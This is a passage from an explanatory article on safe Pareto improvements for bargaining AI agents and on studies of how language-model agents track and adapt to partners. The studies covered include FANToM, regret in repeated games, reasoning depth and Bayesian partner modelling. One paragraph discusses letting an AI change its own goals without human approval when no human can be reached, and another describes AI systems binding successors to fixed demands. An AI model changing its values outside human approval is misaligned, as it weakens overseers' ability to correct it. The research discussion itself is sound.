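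They also prove that no higher floor is possible in general, even if the programs renegotiate many times and have to improve the outcome in every round. Suppose each player believes the other will concede nearly everything in the last round in return for a small concession in each earlier round. Both then concede very little and finish just above (1, 1), although a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would have given each of them 2 on average. Other beliefs can lead to much better results, but these are not guaranteed.

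The floor is more useful in some games than in others. In the demand game, the efficient divisions run from 60–40 to 40–60, so the floor is 40 each, well above the −20 from a fight. If either side could demand the full 100, the floor would be 0 each. Both sides would still avoid the damage of a fight, but the floor would not help an agent that needed a share of the resource to survive.

### Would a softer landing invite tougher demands?

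A safe improvement is safe only for a given pair of demands. The agents may choose different demands if they know that a failed negotiation will do less harm, just as an insured driver may take more risks. In the demand game, if both agents think there is a 60% chance that the other will give way, an agreement to replace the fight with something milder may make each more willing to hold out.

| If both demand 60, each gets | An agent demands 60 when p is above | Result when both put p at 60% |
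|---|---|---|
| −20 (a real fight) | 75% | Both demand 40 and get 40 |
| 20 | 50% | Both demand 60 and get 20 |
| 40 (the Pareto meet minimum) | 0% | Both demand 60 and get 40 |

The milder conflict in the middle row leaves each agent with half of what it would have had without the agreement. The floor in the bottom row prevents this loss, but it removes every reason to be cautious, so an agent that would have got 60 from a cautious partner now gets 40.

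DiGiovanni (2026) treats mismatched beliefs as a central difficulty in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems. The agenda describes two conditions that an agent's demands might have to meet before others would join an agreement to avoid costly conflict. One of them, participation independence, requires the agent to demand the same amount whether or not its counterpart takes part. Renegotiation programs meet this condition because they calculate the default outcome from the two original programs.

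Foreknowledge independence is stricter than participation independence. It requires the agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that its counterpart would not take part. An agent that expects the agreement to make any conflict less costly might demand 60 from everybody, when it would have demanded only 40 if it had expected a real fight. Its demand doesn't depend on what the counterpart does, so it meets participation independence. But if the counterpart has not joined and also demands 60, they end up in a conflict that would not have happened without the agreement. DiGiovanni reports that researchers have not settled whether this stricter condition is necessary.

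An agent may also worry that opponents who stay out of the agreement will bargain harder against those who join. DiGiovanni and colleagues' theorems assume that each player is certain this won't happen. The argument for the assumption is that a player can offer the fallback only to opponents who don't bargain harder against players who renegotiate. An opponent who bargained harder would lose the fallback, and with it the reason to do so.

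That argument holds only if opponents look closely at each other's programs. An opponent might use a cruder rule, such as demanding more from anyone who renegotiates at all. DiGiovanni also acknowledges a flaw in the published method, which offers the fallback to every opponent with the right kind of program, however aggressively it renegotiates. An aggressive opponent therefore has little to lose. Making the offer conditional appears to solve the problem, but the agenda lists a formal check as future work.

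### Reading programs and keeping commitments

The theory assumes that each program can read the other exactly and confirm how it would have behaved against different opponents. Otherwise, a player couldn't tell whether its opponent had raised its demands because a fallback was available. It is hard to see how two large neural networks could prove this to each other. DiGiovanni suggests investigating whether surrogate goals may be easier to verify, since a counterpart might need to check only that the agent's goals have changed and that the agent is free to act on them.

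Some human institutions come closer to the theory. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention climate bills that would bind one country if others passed matching laws, and blockchain contracts that execute automatically when another party's contract meets their terms.

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause the conflict that safe improvements are meant to soften. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If commitments take time to verify, both systems may bind their successors before either sees the other's commitment. Each system could promise to back down if the demands prove incompatible, but it may fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more.

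The theorems also assume that both players commit at the same time and know each other's payoffs. A player can be wrong about which program its opponent will submit, but not about what its opponent wants. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that conditional disclosure could help extend the method to cover private information, so the two remedies may work best together. When one side commits first, its willingness to renegotiate could reveal something, perhaps that it fears a fight. DiGiovanni says unpublished work found that the main argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitment, but that this needs to be checked more precisely.

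### What the research agenda leaves open

The case for safe improvements so far consists of theorems and worked examples. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current AI models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements, and whether the models suggest the improvements when they would clearly help. DiGiovanni reports that current models have mostly reasoned poorly about the subject, even when given a lot of background material, but he describes this evidence as anecdotal. He also warns that results from current models may not carry over to later ones.

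DiGiovanni thinks highly capable AI systems would probably adopt safe improvements without outside help, but he worries that earlier decisions could remove the option. For example, a developer might forbid its AI from ever changing its values without human approval. That is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a conflict had left no humans to ask. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach a human.

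The order of decisions may also matter. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before deciding how to bargain will care about threats to that goal, so it has a reason not to provoke them. If it sets its demands first, it can be reckless, because it knows that later threats will target something it doesn't yet value. Its counterparts would then have good reason to ignore the surrogate and threaten what it really cares about.

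## How well do language-model agents model their partners?

DiGiovanni's evidence that current AI models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements is anecdotal, but researchers have tested language models on some of the simpler skills that bargaining and teamwork depend on. Developers increasingly use these models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as agents that act for people.

A language model can predict a partner correctly in one answer and fail to use that prediction in the next, whereas game theory usually assumes that a planner acts on its predictions.

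### Tracking what other people know

Many tests measure only prediction. FANToM, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues (2023), gives a model a written conversation in which, for example, someone leaves, misses some news and comes back. The model then answers questions about what that person believes and who has heard the news. Under the strictest scoring, it passes a scenario only if it answers every such question correctly.

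GPT-4 had the best score in 2023, at 12.3%. In a later rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above 60%. The graduate students who took the original test scored 87.5%. The rerun does not cover the newer models OpenAI and Anthropic have since released.

The comparison with people is only approximate, because the rerun used 174 of the 870 sets of questions and another language model marked the answers. Some of the official answers are also debatable. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives later, and Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition. The tested model answered that he believes she does, which is reasonable if he has mistaken her for Elena.

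The models did better when they could choose between two stated answers than when they had to list everyone who knew something. People scored about the same on both kinds of question. This suggests the models don't always answer from one consistent picture of who knows what. The test can't show whether a model would act on its answers, because the model only reads the conversation and makes no decisions.

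### Good predictions, poor play

In *Position* (2025), Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues argue that most tests of this kind don't measure the ability that matters, which is adapting to a partner. They call this "functional theory of mind" and distinguish it from "literal theory of mind", which is predicting what the partner will do. They measure adaptation by the model's regret.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers had each model play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win scored 1 point and a loss scored −1. Choosing at random would give an average regret of 1 per round. The researchers also asked each model to predict the partner's next move, and calculated the regret that would have resulted from playing the best response to those predictions.

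| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

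LLaMA-2 70B predicted almost all of its opponent's moves in rock-paper-scissors but still did little better than chance. Playing rock, paper and scissors equally often is sensible against an unknown opponent, but not against one that has already played rock 50 times in a row.

The prediction scores may also make the models look more perceptive than they were, because continuing a list like "rock, rock, rock" is close to what language models learn to do in their initial training. The LLaMA-2 models with extra training for conversation predicted slightly worse than the versions without it, but played slightly better.

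Better predictions would not have solved the problem. Riemer and colleagues gave another model, LLaMA-3 70B Instruct, the payoffs and its partner's next action, so it only had to look up the best reply. Its regret was 0.24 per round, or 0.15 when the instructions stressed maximising its reward. The simple learning program had a regret of 0.08, although it had to discover the payoffs by playing.

Removing the record of earlier rounds raised the model's regret from 0.15 to 1.28, which is worse than choosing at random, even though the model still had the partner's next move and the payoffs. It had apparently relied on the record instead of working out which move would win. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, removing the record reduced its regret from 0.77 to 0.21, so extra information could also make its choices worse.

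DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, showed the opposite pattern. It predicted fewer than two thirds of its partner's moves in rock-paper-scissors but played almost perfectly. An agent can play this well without predicting its partner, by repeating whatever has been winning.

The same model was less reliable with partners that responded to its moves, as tit-for-tat does. In rock-paper-scissors, its regret rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the simple program. In the prisoner's dilemma, its regret was 4.79, compared with 0.25, even though it correctly predicted 89% of its partner's moves. But it did better than the simple program in a game where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. It was the newest model in the main experiments, which covered only open models and so don't show how today's strongest systems would do.

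*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes a similar failure in teamwork. Two agents, Alice and Bob, were searching rooms for objects. Alice correctly noted that Bob was in an unexplored office, then went to the same office and duplicated his work.

Sometimes, though, a model does act on its beliefs about its partner, and the main problem is that those beliefs are often wrong. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examined a model's reasoning as it played a repeated game of cooperation and defection. With a tit-for-tat partner, the model learned to cooperate when it had identified the partner correctly. But it ended almost half of these rounds with the wrong idea of its partner, and was biased towards defection.

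### Reasoning to the wrong depth

An agent can also predict its partner badly because it overestimates or underestimates how deeply the partner reasons. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) classify agents by the depth of their reasoning about each other. A depth-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. A depth-1 agent assumes its partner is at depth 0, and a depth-2 agent assumes its partner is at depth 1.

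In the simplest game, two agents each choose A or B at the same time. Both earn 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Suppose each sees only the other's last choice, and both have just chosen A. A depth-0 agent switches to B because B differs from the A it has just seen. A depth-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A depth-2 agent expects its partner to reason this way and stay with A, so it switches to B.

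The table shows the next two rounds with a depth-0 partner.

| Agent's depth | Next round: agent, partner | Round after: agent, partner | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, one level too few | B, B | A, A | 0 |
| 1, the right level | A, B | A, B | 10 |
| 2, one level too many | B, B | A, A | 0 |

The depth-2 agent reasons further than the depth-0 agent but makes the same mistake. Two depth-1 agents also fail, because each waits for the other to switch. In this game, agents coordinate only if their depths differ by one. Any other pairing at these depths scores nothing, whereas two agents that chose by coin toss would average 37.5 points over the experiment's 15 rounds.

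This result follows almost directly from the rules, since there are only two choices. The other tasks are a better test of whether depth matters. In two of them, agents had to reach their destinations on a small grid without blocking each other. In the last, a version of the cooking game Overcooked, they had to make and deliver onion soup. Mu and colleagues ran each pairing 30 times, used LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct throughout, and reported no results with newer models.

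They also built an agent that estimates its partner's depth. The agent predicts what a partner at depth 0, 1 or 2 would do and counts the wrong predictions for each depth. One version always uses the depth with the fewest mistakes so far. Another chooses a depth at random, giving each one a weight that falls by about 63% with every mistake. Both versions then pick the action that goes best with the predicted move.

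| Task | Fixed depths, one apart | Fixed depths, other pairs | Fewest-mistakes agent, fixed-depth partner | Two fewest-mistakes agents | Two random-choice agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, seeing the last choice (points out of 75) | 75 | 0 | 70–75 | 0 | 68.2 |
| A or B, seeing running totals (points out of 75) | 75 | 0–22 | 70–75 | 0 | 64.3 |
| First grid (steps, limit 30) | 5.9–6.1 | 23.4–30 | 5.9–7.8 | 20.9 | 7.6 |
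| Second grid (steps, limit 30) | 7.1–8.1 | 29.9–30 | 7.0–10.5 | 27.2 | 8.6 |
| Cooking (steps, limit 100) | 43.8–51.0 | 83.5–100 | 43.5–52.2 | 51.2 | 50.5 |

Both versions worked well with partners whose depth was fixed. In the A-or-B game, the fewest-mistakes agent failed to coordinate with a depth-1 partner in only one round, probably because it began by assuming depth 0. But two copies of this agent never coordinated in that game. They started with the same estimate, saw the same failure and revised the estimate in the same way, so they kept making the same choice as each other. The other version could break this pattern because it had a random element.

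Reasoning depth matters less when a task has many good solutions or the agents behave less predictably. When Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the model's answers more random, mismatched pairs earned 35 to 66 points, while pairs with depths one apart earned 47 to 74. Instructions fixed how deeply the agents reasoned in these experiments, so the results don't show how often language models would choose mismatched depths by themselves.

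### Keeping the belief outside the model

A language model's own beliefs about a partner can become less reliable over time. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how models updated their beliefs with how Bayes' rule would update them. Early in a game, beliefs inferred from a model's internal activity followed the rule much more closely than the beliefs it stated. As the interaction went on, the updates followed the rule less closely.

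*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate program for the updating. Its system, BayesBeliefAgent, plays a cooking game in which each job, such as washing plates or chopping meat, takes several steps. The language model chooses the agent's next job. The separate program keeps a probability for each job the partner might be doing and updates these probabilities after each of the partner's steps.

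Suppose there are two possible jobs, and the partner has finished washing three times and never chopped. The program adds 1 to each count, so it starts with a probability of 80% for washing and 20% for chopping. The partner then does something that has a 2% chance if it is washing and a 50% chance if it is chopping. The probability of chopping rises to about 86%.

The program also checks how likely the partner's recent steps were under its previous best guess. If that probability is below 4%, the program can interrupt the agent's current job and request a new plan from the language model. It does this only if the guess had a probability of at least 65% and had stayed the same for three updates. It also waits at least six steps between interruptions, so that one odd movement doesn't cause constant replanning.

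The 4% rule is cruder than Albrecht and colleagues' test because it multiplies the probabilities of up to ten steps without adjusting for the number of steps. Ten unsurprising steps, each with a 70% chance, have a combined probability of under 3%. In practice, interruptions were rare, averaging between 0.3 and 9.3 per game.

Goel and colleagues tested BayesBeliefAgent with 12 new partners, each trained to favour or avoid particular jobs. They grouped the partners by whether their preferences concerned plates, cooking or fetching ingredients. ProAgent and Hypothetical Minds also use language models, while TALENTS is a program trained specifically for the game. The table gives average scores in two kitchens, with GPT-4o as BayesBeliefAgent's language model.

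| Kitchen | Partners' preferences | BayesBeliefAgent | ProAgent | Hypothetical Minds | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Plates | 1,533 | 732 | 608 | 1,212 |
| Open | Cooking | 337 | 388 | 369 | 398 |
| Open | Ingredients | 1,420 | 549 | 480 | 1,101 |
| Ring | Plates | 663 | 313 | 388 | 1,019 |
| Ring | Cooking | 231 | 161 | 188 | 935 |
| Ring | Ingredients | 506 | 271 | 275 | 1,237 |

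BayesBeliefAgent usually beat the other language-model agents, often by a wide margin, but TALENTS outscored it in four of the six settings. In a third kitchen, where the players depended on each other for almost everything, all the agents scored close to zero. Using the newer GPT-5.2 raised BayesBeliefAgent's score in three of the six settings shown and lowered it in the other three.

BayesBeliefAgent's advantage was mainly in acting on correct inferences about its partner. In the open kitchen, it identified its partner's job correctly 79% of the time, compared with 78% for the comparison agent. When the agents identified the job correctly, BayesBeliefAgent still chose an unhelpful job for itself in 20% of decisions, compared with 41% for the other agent. The main text calls the other agent ProAgent, but the appendix describes it as BayesBeliefAgent without interruptions, and the differences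 match the appendix's separate results for that version. If the appendix is correct, the comparison isolates the effect of interrupting.

When a partner in the open kitchen did something that contradicted the agent's guess, BayesBeliefAgent found a complementary job within three steps 66% of the time, compared with 39% for the comparison agent. Turning off interruptions lowered the average score in most settings, but the difference was statistically clear in only two of seven. Replanning every ten steps earned similar scores overall, so the clearest advantage of the more selective method is that it calls the language model less often. With the plate-washing group in the open kitchen, it replanned twice per game instead of 43 times.

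The partners in these tests changed jobs but kept the same preferences. Goel and colleagues did not study human partners who change strategy during a game, which they leave to future work. They also acknowledge that people wrote the list of possible jobs by hand, and they report no test with a partner whose behaviour matches no job on the list. With such a partner, the program could be too uncertain to interrupt, or it could confidently infer the wrong job.

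### Bargaining over private values

In a negotiation, an agent has to infer what the other side wants from the offers it makes and accepts. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared how people, language models and Bayesian programs do this. Three players each began with ten chips of every colour. Everyone valued a green chip at $0.50, but each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. They took turns proposing trades, for nine turns in all.

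The researchers had 216 people play the games, then ran the same games with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian programs. Each group played only against its own kind. The table shows each group's total gain as a share of the maximum possible.

| Chip colours | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 42% | 74% |
| 3 | 59% | 62% | 42% | 80% |
| 4 | 54% | 54% | 37% | 73% |

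GPT-4o matched people's results, but it often offered more chips than it asked for, whereas people tended to offer about as many as they asked for. In the three-colour game, it earned an average of $0.44 per accepted proposal, compared with $1.21 for people and $3.17 for the Bayesian programs. Two smaller but newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did worse overall, mostly proposing one-for-one swaps that gained them almost nothing.

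These figures don't measure how well the language models understood what their partners wanted. An agent could make a generous offer because it misjudged the other player's values, or because it judged them correctly and wanted to avoid a refusal. To distinguish the two, an experiment would have to ask the models to predict their partners' values as well as to trade.

The Bayesian programs had the advantage of playing copies of themselves. Each assumed that the others would accept any trade that benefited them and never propose one that didn't, which was true of the copies. After every trade, it permanently ruled out any values for the other players that didn't fit this assumption. That would be risky against an opponent like Gemini 1.5 Pro, which lost an average of $0.31 on its accepted proposals in the two-colour game. A Bayesian program that saw one of these losing offers would rule out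 Gemini's real values.

### Recovering from a wrong belief

A direct test of recovery would give a model a false belief about its partner's preferences and then have the partner act in ways that contradict that belief. A search of preprints since June 2025 found no such test. The experiment would be simple to run. Suppose a model starts out 95% sure that its partner prefers tea, and that someone who prefers coffee is three times as likely to choose coffee each time as someone who prefers tea. By Bayes' rule, the model should favour coffee after the partner has chosen it three times, because 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 exceeds the initial odds of 19 to 1 for tea. Researchers could record when the model's prediction changes and whether its actions change at the same time.

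The closest existing work studies mistakes that models make on their own. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) includes simulated users who leave an agent's wrong assumption uncorrected, which exploits the agent's tendency to settle on the first plausible interpretation it produces. An agent that settles on its first interpretation of a person's preferences may never ask the question that would reveal its mistake.
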